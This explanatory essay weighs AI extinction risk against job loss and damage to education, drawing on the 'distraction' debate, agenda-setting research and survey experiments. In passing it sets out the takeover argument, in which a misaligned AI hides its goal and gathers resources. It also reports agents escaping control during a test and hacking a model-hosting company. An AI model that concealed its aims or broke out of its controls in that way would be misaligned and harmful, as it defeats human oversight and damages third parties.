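# Whether AI harms such as job loss, damage to education and extinction should be prioritised against one another

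## The dispute and the harms involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) could put people out of work, harm students' learning and, according to some of the people who build it, kill everyone. Researchers, company staff and journalists disagree about which of these harms deserves the most concern, and some of them argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the rest. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who studies AI at work, made a mild version of that argument in an interview with the news site Axios on 2 November 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Wharton's Mollick*). Asked about researchers who warn of existential risk, he said, "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but he feared that the focus on it was "stealing all the attention".

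Mollick named jobs first. He wants policy to encourage firms to use AI to help workers do more, not to replace them. He also said that AI is damaging schools, although it could become a tutor for everyone. *Co-Existence* (Mollick, 2026), the book that prompted the interview, discusses what AI means for jobs, companies and children's schools. He accepts that extinction deserves worry, but he fears that once public alarm settles on it, people will be unable to talk about anything else. His complaint depends on this prediction, and he offers no evidence for it in the interview.

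### Extinction, labour displacement and damage to education

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained the two routes that people who fear human extinction from AI usually have in mind. One is catastrophic misuse, in which somebody uses a powerful system to make a biological weapon or to cripple the infrastructure that keeps people alive. The other is takeover by a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Richard Seymour regards takeover as a fantasy, but he sets out the steps of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A system can become highly capable without becoming ethical, and training may give it a goal that nobody chose. It would then have a reason to hide that goal until it can act, and to gather resources such as laboratories, military systems and money to hire people. Seymour objects that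 a language model has no goals of its own, only regular behaviour that observers describe as goals.

The word "doom" often covers more than extinction. Some people use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over society. "Existential risk" is the wider term for all these outcomes, including extinction. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), for example, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, says he expects humans to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if companies build it without better alignment methods. He says "most people could die" as a result. This outcome would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

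Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or wages because AI does work that employers used to pay people for. The term covers anything from a firm that stops hiring beginners to an economy in which nobody will pay for most human labour, and people who worry about "jobs" do not always say which they mean. Mollick expects AI to change jobs more than eliminate them. According to a Chinese report by IT之家, *沃顿教授：转行技工难以抵御 AI 冲击，四类核心能力才是破局关键*, he told Business Insider that nobody can be sure whether the number of programmers will rise or fall, even though AI has changed programming more than any other trade.

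A chatbot that behaves as a helpful assistant damages education when it answers a question the student needed to work out, because people retain little of what they did not have to work for. Business Today's *ChatGPT made homework easier, but grades fell 17%* reports this explanation from Mollick's book. Some critics fear a more lasting loss. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), describes graduates with poorer memories and less ability to persist with a hard problem, and borrows the phrase "cognitive surrender" for the habit behind these problems.

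Mollick thinks schools can adapt. Teachers can set closed-book and oral exams, and pupils can use AI as a tutor after class. IT之家 reports that he worries more about apprenticeship. Beginners in banks and consultancies used to learn the trade by doing dull work for low pay. Now a beginner can hand that work to a chatbot without being able to judge the result, and a manager may see no reason to hire a beginner. Job loss and damage to education are the same event here, which is one reason to be careful with any scheme that scores them separately.

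### How the harms differ

Extinction is the most severe of these outcomes by a wide margin. In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) compared it with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, setting the crew of seven against eight billion people and the future of the biosphere. Extinction also cannot be reversed. A worker who loses a job may find another or receive state support, though earnings and standing do not always return. A school can go back to supervised exams, but pupils who missed years of practice do not get those years back.

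The order changes when harms are ranked by timing or evidence. Students already use chatbots for their assignments, and researchers can compare those who do with those who do not. Economists can count jobs, even if they disagree about why the number fell. Nobody can observe a rate of human extinction, so estimates rely on reasoning about future systems, specialists' judgement and the behaviour of today's models. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has given a figure himself, but Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Michael Vermeer, who studies technology risks at the research organisation RAND, would call such estimates prophecies, because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test (Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026). Price argues, however, that risk managers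 nearly always work with rough and contested probabilities, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice.

Writers on both sides commonly divide these harms into "present" and "future" ones, with extinction alone in the second group, but this division works badly because the job loss that people fear most, in which AI does most paid work, is also a forecast. Some displacement may have begun, but the forecast of much greater job loss depends on much the same expectation of rapid progress as the forecast of extinction. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, pointed out that the same companies predict both that their product will make its customers economically useless and that it may kill them. Mollick described the harms he thinks people neglect as "already going to happen", which is also a prediction.

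The division between present and future harms also fails because part of what alarms people about takeover has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate, as writing that the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. Michael Hiltzik, the columnist who reported Vermeer's view in the Los Angeles Times, blames OpenAI, which had switched off safeguards for the test. They disagree about what the incident means for the future, but on either view it is a present harm.

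### From the 2023 statement to the 2026 warnings

The dispute predates 2023, but warnings that year revived it. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Hinton began to speak publicly about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied on 15 May that people should focus on today's problems, which experts had been warning about for years.

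Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted governments and companies to treat preventing such an extinction as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

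The statement compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, not with job loss, schooling or any other harm from AI, and "a global priority" leaves room for others. Later critics have nonetheless often treated it as a demand that extinction come first. A preamble referred to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported, and the Center for AI Safety added in its release that it was crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. But the signatories chose to put only extinction in the sentence itself. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and did not mention unemployment or schools.

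Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that extinction would be terrible but argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They reasoned that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. Since they were not, they presumably believed the danger was some way off, so the harms that people could reduce immediately should come first.

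In June 2023 the journal *Nature* took the same side more bluntly, in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called talk of existential risk fearmongering and likened it to a magician's sleight of hand. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog, complained that the editors had dismissed the concern without engaging with it. Price and Connelly (2023) criticised the editorial in July, in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price later called the polarisation between the two camps itself "a wholly unnecessary distraction" from important issues. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), an essay on the blog of the medical journal BMJ, made a similar complaint to *Nature*'s, arguing that doomsday talk made displaced creative work, misinformation and loss of privacy seem trivial.

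The dispute returned at a much larger scale on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, by Axios's count. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", according to Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If the staff are right about the dates, the argument from timing that Lazar and his co-authors made in 2023 loses its main support, but critics deny that the staff are in a position to know.

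Fortune (2026) called this the first time that an AI warning had truly gone mainstream, but Lazar and colleagues had written in May 2023 that extinction risk was going mainstream that year. Alarm about extinction has risen at least twice, and each time the same objection followed within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued on 10 September that AI was already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026) blames that talk for the wealth and power of the leading companies. The science writer Philip Ball made the objection in the headline *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball 2026). Donald Trump also rejected the warnings. According to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants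 global rules* (Constantin 2026), he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the AI race to China.

### Four separate questions

People in this dispute often fail to address each other's arguments because they are answering different questions. One question is which harm would be most severe if it happened. Coxon's claim that "No other human activity poses this level of danger" combines an answer to that question with a judgement of how likely extinction is. Critics usually contest the likelihood of extinction, or the relevance of its severity to what anyone should do next, rather than the severity itself.

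Where extra effort should go depends on how much good it would do and how much others are already doing, as well as on how severe and likely each harm is. Suppose a government can pay for ten more officials. It might think extinction far worse than cheating in exams and still assign them to exams, because it believes they could fix the exams but would make no difference to extinction. Another government might think mass unemployment the more likely harm and still assign its ten officials to AI security, because thousands of civil servants already work on employment.

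Whether attention to one harm reduces attention to another, as Mollick worries, is a question of fact that one can test without deciding which harm is worst. Ranking extinction first, or dismissing it entirely, does not settle whether talk of it hurts efforts to protect workers.

Ranking the harms may not always be necessary. An editor with space for one story has to choose, but a parliament that can pass laws on both school exams and dangerous models may not have to. Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, but admits that limited time and money force choices.

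One of three positions in this dispute is that extinction should take priority. Company staff such as Coxon, Hubinger and Marks come closest to this view, although in their posts they described the size of the danger and did not rank it against job loss or damage to education. Bengio gave a reason to act quickly, telling New Humanist that people may not get the decades to respond that they had with climate change.

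Lazar and his co-authors put present harms first, as do the editors of *Nature* and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI. Gebru called the claims of existential risk overblown in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the industry, objects to waiting for a threat that reaches even the most privileged person in the world, because waiting implies that harm to everyone else did not count (quoted in Belshaw, *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*). These critics agree more on giving extinction lower priority than on which harms should come first. Hiltzik names job losses and environmental damage from data centres, Marcetic adds war and students' learning, and Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that Gebru is concerned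 with discrimination, opaque decisions and concentrated power. GZERO Media urged people who warn of doom to talk about bioweapons and cybersecurity instead, which would do little to protect jobs or education.

The third position is that no ranking is needed. Brauner and Chan (2023) defended it most directly in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Both were doctoral researchers who had helped gather signatures for the extinction statement. They called the choice between ongoing harms and extinction a false dichotomy because both have the same causes. Mollick's view is similar in that he asks for more attention to jobs and schools without asking anyone to stop worrying about extinction, but he treats attention as limited.

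## The argument that attention to extinction crowds out other harms

Mollick's fear that extinction is taking all the attention is a short version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction does harm by crowding out action on present harms. Four AI researchers made the argument at greater length in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas et al., 2023), soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. They argued that making extinction a global priority would necessarily divert attention and resources from harms such as AI's effect on workers. Three of them worked at universities in Montreal, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. In September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Albergotti made a version of the argument in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warning that people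 who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, including damage to the economy.

Richards and his co-authors argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so a whole society can end up focusing on one subject. Regulators worried about a rogue superintelligence may then write rules that do not suit other problems. For example, limiting the open release of AI models makes sense to someone who fears a system spreading beyond human control, but it could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about how their work affects existential risk, they might spend less time checking whether their results can be reproduced or whether their models amplify social biases.

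Richards and colleagues think that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere but have not considered the effects of their warnings. They accept that talk of rogue AI can make policymakers notice AI safety, and they want some research on extinction to continue. But they object to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

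1. Attention is limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a growing share of it.
3. That share comes from other AI harms, not from unrelated subjects.
4. The lost attention would have produced protection against those harms.
5. Therefore, talk of extinction leaves people worse protected against them.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If extinction took airtime from sport rather than from job loss, or if more airtime for job loss would not have led to new policy, workers would be no worse off.

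### Limits on attention

The evidence that attention is limited comes mainly from research on agenda-setting, the process by which some issues win public attention. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. In their model, social problems compete for it in "public arenas", such as the news media, each of which has a finite "carrying capacity". Success in one arena helps a problem grow in others, but the problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. Human extinction is more dramatic than a fall in the hiring of trainees, so the model gives some reason to expect extinction to compete well for attention.

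Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication researcher, developed a stricter, zero-sum theory, in which one issue can gain attention only if another loses it. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, pointed out that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried about eight. People named at most four or five important issues on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked. Zhu considered the public's limit the most fundamental, because extra channels do not give viewers more capacity to care.

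He tested the theory on the three issues that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He counted stories on the *New York Times* front page and the three networks' evening news over 48 weeks. He also used 16 national polls, filling the gaps between them by interpolation, to estimate how many people considered each issue the country's most important problem. In simplified notation, his model was:

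ΔP = b × Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c × Σ(Nᵢ × P)

P is the share of the public most concerned about an issue, and M is the amount of news about it. Qᵢ is the share most concerned about a competing issue, Nᵢ is the amount of news about that competing issue, and ΔP is the change in P by the following week. An issue gains followers when news about it reaches people most concerned about a competing issue, and loses them when news about a competing issue reaches its own followers. b and c measure the strength of these two effects.

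The deficit and the war did compete for attention. News about the deficit drew people away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. News about the war drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again when the military build-up intensified. But news about either one made people more worried about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters, who often speculated about damage to the economy when covering those stories. Stories about extinction from AI that mention unemployment could likewise make people more worried about jobs.

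Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships he measured fitted his prediction, but two of those four were not statistically significant. The polls may also have exaggerated competition. If each person can name only one "most important problem", an issue can gain only if other answers lose, even if nobody has stopped caring about anything. Zhu warned that he had studied only three issues and that patterns in national totals might not hold for individuals. He also cited a study which found that news coverage of three related subjects, AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, was either independent or mutually reinforcing.

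Thirty years later Zhu returned to the question with much more data. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) analysed Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly competed, with no change in the balance over that period. Competition was more likely between issues that involve materialistic values, which in this field means economic and physical security. Issues that involve postmaterialistic values, such as self-expression, were more likely to increase attention to each other. Fear for one's job and fear for one's life both look materialistic, so this finding favours the distraction argument.

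These studies are strong evidence that attention is limited, but they compare whole subjects, such as war and the economy. They show that AI might have to compete with inflation for public concern, but not that one harm from AI competes with another, which the study of related diseases gives some reason to doubt. There is also reason to expect job loss to keep people's attention. According to Zhu, Hilgartner and Bosk thought that people deal first with problems that affect them directly and may have little compassion left for anything else. A translator who is losing clients to a chatbot, for example, is unlikely to stop worrying about it because she has read about superintelligence.

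### Share and amount

Extinction's share of attention can grow without other harms losing any, if total attention to AI grows enough. Suppose AI receives 100 units of attention, such as news stories or hours of committee time, with 10 going to extinction and 90 to other AI harms. The table shows how attention to those other harms changes with the total and extinction's share.

| | Total attention to AI | Extinction | Other AI harms |
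|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 |
| Large rise in the total, larger share for extinction | 150 | 45 (30%) | 105 |
| Small rise in the total, larger share for extinction | 110 | 33 (30%) | 77 |
| Large rise in the total, same share for extinction | 150 | 15 (10%) | 135 |

Suppose extinction's share of attention triples from 10% to 30%. If total attention rises from 100 units to 150 over the same period, other harms get 15 units more than before. If it rises only to 110, they get 13 fewer. They get the same amount as before if the total rises to about 129. A critic who shows only that extinction takes up a larger share of the debate therefore hasn't shown that other harms have lost attention.

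Attention to other harms can rise even if talk of extinction crowds them out, because crowding out means that they receive less attention than they would have without that talk. Suppose total attention rises to 150 units and attention to other harms rises from 90 to 105. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether warnings about extinction reduced attention to other harms. If a popular new chatbot would have raised the total to 150 anyway, with extinction still at 10%, other harms would have received 135 units without the warnings, so they lost 30. If the warnings caused the whole rise, other harms would otherwise have stayed at 90, so they gained 15.

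Richards and colleagues expect attention to extinction to distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as well as from AI's other harms. But attention taken from climate change does not reduce the attention paid to job loss. If most of the new attention comes from subjects outside AI, climate campaigners have a good complaint, while people who worry about AI and jobs may even have gained. The agenda-setting studies would lead one to expect this if the public treats AI as a single subject.

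Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about other harms by showing some people such warnings, showing others something else and comparing their concerns. Experiments like these help answer the question, which before-and-after counts cannot settle.

### From attention to protection

Attention to a harm protects people only if someone acts on it. The economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then gives way to boredom, often without much change in the problem itself. He also observed that institutions created while interest is high tend to survive after it fades. Crowding out attention to a harm could therefore prevent the creation of an agency or law that would have lasted for decades, which would be more serious than a few months of lost news coverage.

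The same observation weakens the argument where institutions already deal with the harm. Labour ministries and exam boards may be slow to respond to AI, but their staff, budgets and legal powers do not depend on this month's news. A loss of attention would do more damage to a new kind of protection that no department is responsible for, such as a fund for workers whom AI replaces.

Competition between issues should also increase closer to the point of decision. Zhu described agenda-setting as a series of filters, each with less capacity than the one before. Interest groups can raise many issues, the media cover fewer, and lawmakers take up fewer still. The public might therefore worry about both extinction and jobs while a legislature takes up only one bill. If that bill addressed extinction, workers would lose out even though surveys showed no crowding out.

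*Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, an anonymous forum post, gives two examples of how this could happen. In one, a client pays lawyers to draft a bill against extinction, and they neglect to include anything on current harms. The other is a meeting with a politician who has very little time. Time that a campaigner uses to discuss extinction with the politician can't be used to discuss other harms. But the lawyers' time depends on what the client will pay for. If the client would never have paid for a bill to protect workers, the workers have lost nothing.

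### Deflection and rules that suit incumbents

Critics who argue that attention to extinction crowds out other harms often make two accusations against AI companies as well. The first is that companies deliberately talk about extinction to deflect questions about what their products are doing now. The second is that they use the fear of extinction to win rules that suit large, established firms. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists these separately among the ways that such talk can benefit companies. Talk of distant dangers can help a company avoid questions about copyright and surveillance. Burdensome regulation can keep out smaller competitors, and a company can appear to welcome regulation while its less dramatic products escape it. The list also includes better publicity, easier recruitment and more investment.

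An October 2026 essay in Arc Digital accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but describes apocalyptic fantasies as potentially "a useful distraction" for anyone who opposes proven ways of managing disruptive technology. Such opponents could include politicians who do not want to pay for retraining, as well as chief executives.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. Showing crowding out requires measuring attention and estimating what it would have been without the talk of extinction, regardless of anyone's motives. Showing deflection requires evidence of purpose, such as internal messages or a pattern of executives bringing up extinction whenever legislators ask about copyright. If a company tried to deflect attention and failed, the accusation would be true even though no other harm had lost attention. Showing that a rule suits incumbents requires comparing what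 it costs a large company with what it costs a small one. Legislators could pass such a rule even when concern about jobs was at a record high, so its passage would not show crowding out.

Bristow and colleagues add that well-meaning academics and campaigners can help companies without intending to, because their warnings make the technology sound powerful. Like the argument made by Richards and his co-authors, this complaint does not depend on doubting anyone's sincerity.

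### Four alleged effects

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors reconstructed the argument from *Nature*'s editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and press reports of critics such as Gebru. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their legislation on future AI. The next premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harms of today's AI. The researchers asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms.

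Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. More investment would not necessarily hurt people working on present harms either, since some of it could pay for solutions.

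They accept that technology executives have a lot of influence over AI policy. But tobacco and energy executives were influential too, and they usually got their way by playing risks down. The co-authors attribute AI executives' influence to money and power they already had. They also argue that warnings of extinction give governments more reason to regulate companies now, so such warnings would be a poor tactic for a firm that wants to regulate itself.

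The co-authors found limited evidence that companies consistently steer the debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to publicise those risks. The co-authors also noted that politicians had introduced laws and orders on present harms, such as California's laws on deepfakes.

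They concluded that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported", but did not rule out some distraction. For example, a company worried about bias might spend money cleaning its training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that work ineffective. They also accepted that companies could distract people by speaking only about abstract future systems and explicitly playing down current harms.

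Their critique is stronger against deflection than against the account that Richards and colleagues gave, because all four effects concern the behaviour of companies, investors or politicians rather than the limits of people's attention. The co-authors cite Richards's essay, but for a separate argument about whether humans could stop a superintelligence in time. They respond only briefly to the claim that attention is scarce, saying that it is not always zero-sum and relying on data that Grunewald collected in 2023, which suggest that interest in present harms held steady or grew. As the worked example shows, this is compatible with crowding out, because interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

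Some of their evidence is also dated. The company statements they discuss are from 2024, but in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development because of the dangers ahead. This makes it harder to maintain that companies seldom direct the debate towards future risks. It is still unproven that companies do so to avoid other questions, and that motive seems less likely when the slowdown they call for would cost them money.

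One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Critics of talk about extinction often have this institute in mind, so he has an interest in the verdict. On the other side, Agüera y Arcas works for a company that could benefit if governments gave extinction less weight. These affiliations don't show that either argument is wrong, but they are a reason to check the evidence rather than rely on the authors' judgement of it.

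### What "distraction" takes for granted

Even proof that attention to extinction crowds out other harms would not show that people had been distracted, because "distracted" implies that they have turned to something less important. A driver watching the road, for example, would not be described as distracted from the radio. If AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone within a decade, a minister who moves staff from job loss to extinction may be making a sensible choice, even though workers are worse protected as a result.

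Richards and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they spend much of their essay arguing that extinction is very unlikely. They compare it with an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but receives little money because other problems are more pressing. The comparison works only for readers who already agree that the probability is low. Bristow and colleagues identify disagreement about this probability as one of the roots of the dispute. One group expects that developers will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, and the other considers this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues attribute disagreements about urgency, how to divide resources and whether resources are zero-sum to this difference. Calling extinction a distraction already assumes an answer about how large the risk is, so the distraction argument cannot settle that question.

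One version of the complaint avoids this problem. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely can still object to talk that takes attention away from workers without making extinction less likely. A month of frightening headlines that produced no safety research, inspections or laws would be a waste, whatever one's estimate of the danger. But a critic who makes this objection has to show that the talk achieves nothing, as well as that it takes attention from workers.

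People who fear extinction use the same premises about scarce attention to make the opposite complaint, that present harms distract from extinction. The forum post lists the usual replies before its writer rejects them: extinction would affect everybody, while current harms affect fewer people; laws already cover current harms, while few cover extinction; and the charge of distraction itself distracts from the possible end of the species. Bristow and colleagues report a similar worry, that dealing only with the harms of today's algorithms is like rearranging the deckchairs on the *Titanic*.

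Richards and colleagues argue that putting extinction first may weaken efforts against known harms, but that "the converse is not true." They reason that work on present dangers also blocks the routes by which a rogue system might kill people. If people learn to resist manipulation by today's chatbots and scammers, for instance, a future system will find it harder to talk them into helping it. That is plausible for manipulation and for autonomous weapons. It is much less plausible for the harms that Mollick named, since neither supervised exams nor retraining for unemployed programmers would restrain a superintelligence, and both would take up ministers' time. If attention to extinction can crowd out work on jobs and schools, the reverse can happen too.

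## Whether worry about extinction reduces worry about jobs and schools

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology holds that a person has a limited capacity for worry, so somebody who becomes more afraid of one threat becomes less afraid of others, even if those are as serious as before. If this is right, talk of extinction could make people care less about jobs and schools. An accountant who reads that AI may kill everyone, for example, would worry less that it will take her job.

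The rival hypothesis is that worry spreads between related threats. If the accountant learns that AI companies cannot fully control their systems, she may trust those companies less in general and worry more about her job and her children's homework too. Worry about extinction and worry about jobs and schools may also be largely unrelated, with each depending on news about its own subject.

People can pay less attention to a problem without worrying about it less. An accountant might spend her evenings reading about superintelligence and still be just as worried about her job. Most of the evidence is about worry, and surveys can detect a change in worry more easily than a change in how people spend their time.

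### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses beforehand. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February, Study 2 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and nobody took part twice.

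In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

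Participants then rated AI's existential risks, its benefits and its immediate risks, which included bias, misinformation and job losses. In Study 1 they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought it was that AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and the significance of its impact if it occurred. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and significance.

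The table gives the estimated effect of the headlines about existential risk. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers who test many hypotheses will find some low P-values by chance. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so they also calculated P-values adjusted for this.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
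|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
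| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, so participants did take them in. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, whereas the finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts negative ones. Only one of those six, from Study 1, is still significant after the adjustment, and the effect was weaker when the question was repeated in Study 3. These results are slight evidence that worry about extinction increases worry about immediate harms, and better evidence that it does not reduce that worry.

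The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, and a result just above the conventional threshold of 0.05 is about as strong as one just below it, so the fall is worth taking seriously. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its estimate is probably more reliable because the study was larger and its participants rated every statement, whereas each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. But a simple average of the two estimates would still be a fall of about 0.15 points.

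The impact question may also be a poor measure of how severe people think these outcomes are. Participants in Study 3 gave existential risks about the same impact as immediate risks and benefits, but few people can believe that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased software.

### How much crowding out the experiments could have missed

Study 3 could have missed a small effect, because a result that is not statistically significant does not rule one out. A rough calculation from the published P-values suggests that, at the 95% confidence level, its ten-point ratings are compatible with a fall of about 0.1 points in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm, and of about 0.2 points in the likelihood or impact of such harm. They are also compatible with rises of 0.3 or 0.4 points.

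On the same scale, the headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.31 points. If each point gained there took a point from the rating for immediate harm, that rating should have fallen by about 0.3 points. Study 3 makes a fall that large very unlikely, but does not rule out one of about 0.1 points. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect than five headlines, and the experiments took place more than two years before staff at Anthropic said publicly that AI could kill everyone.

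Participants rated each harm separately, so a higher score for one did not require a lower score for another. This avoids the problem with the polls Zhu used, but it also means the ratings do not show which harms participants would prioritise. After the experiment, a participant could be just as sure as before that AI will destroy jobs and still want the government to deal with extinction first.

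Worry about extinction could also reduce worry about issues other than AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were, and asked others whether they supported AI policies, but the main article reports no results for either question. It also does not report whether headlines about immediate harms made people less worried about extinction. If they did, that would support the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms distracts from extinction.

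Job losses were one of several immediate risks in the experiments, and the article gives no separate effect for them. It does not list damage to education among those risks. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that worry about extinction does not greatly reduce worry about present harms in general, but much less evidence about the two harms that Mollick named.

### Polls after the September 2026 warnings

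The polls that followed Coxon's resignation are an early test of Mollick's prediction that alarm about extinction would drown out other subjects. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about a threat to human survival and another 35% somewhat concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the exact question as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

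An Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* produced a much lower figure. Of the 2,545 adults surveyed between 9 and 13 October, 33% said there was a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap of 40 percentage points between the two polls is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to a change in opinion in October. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be very concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival without calling the risk high.

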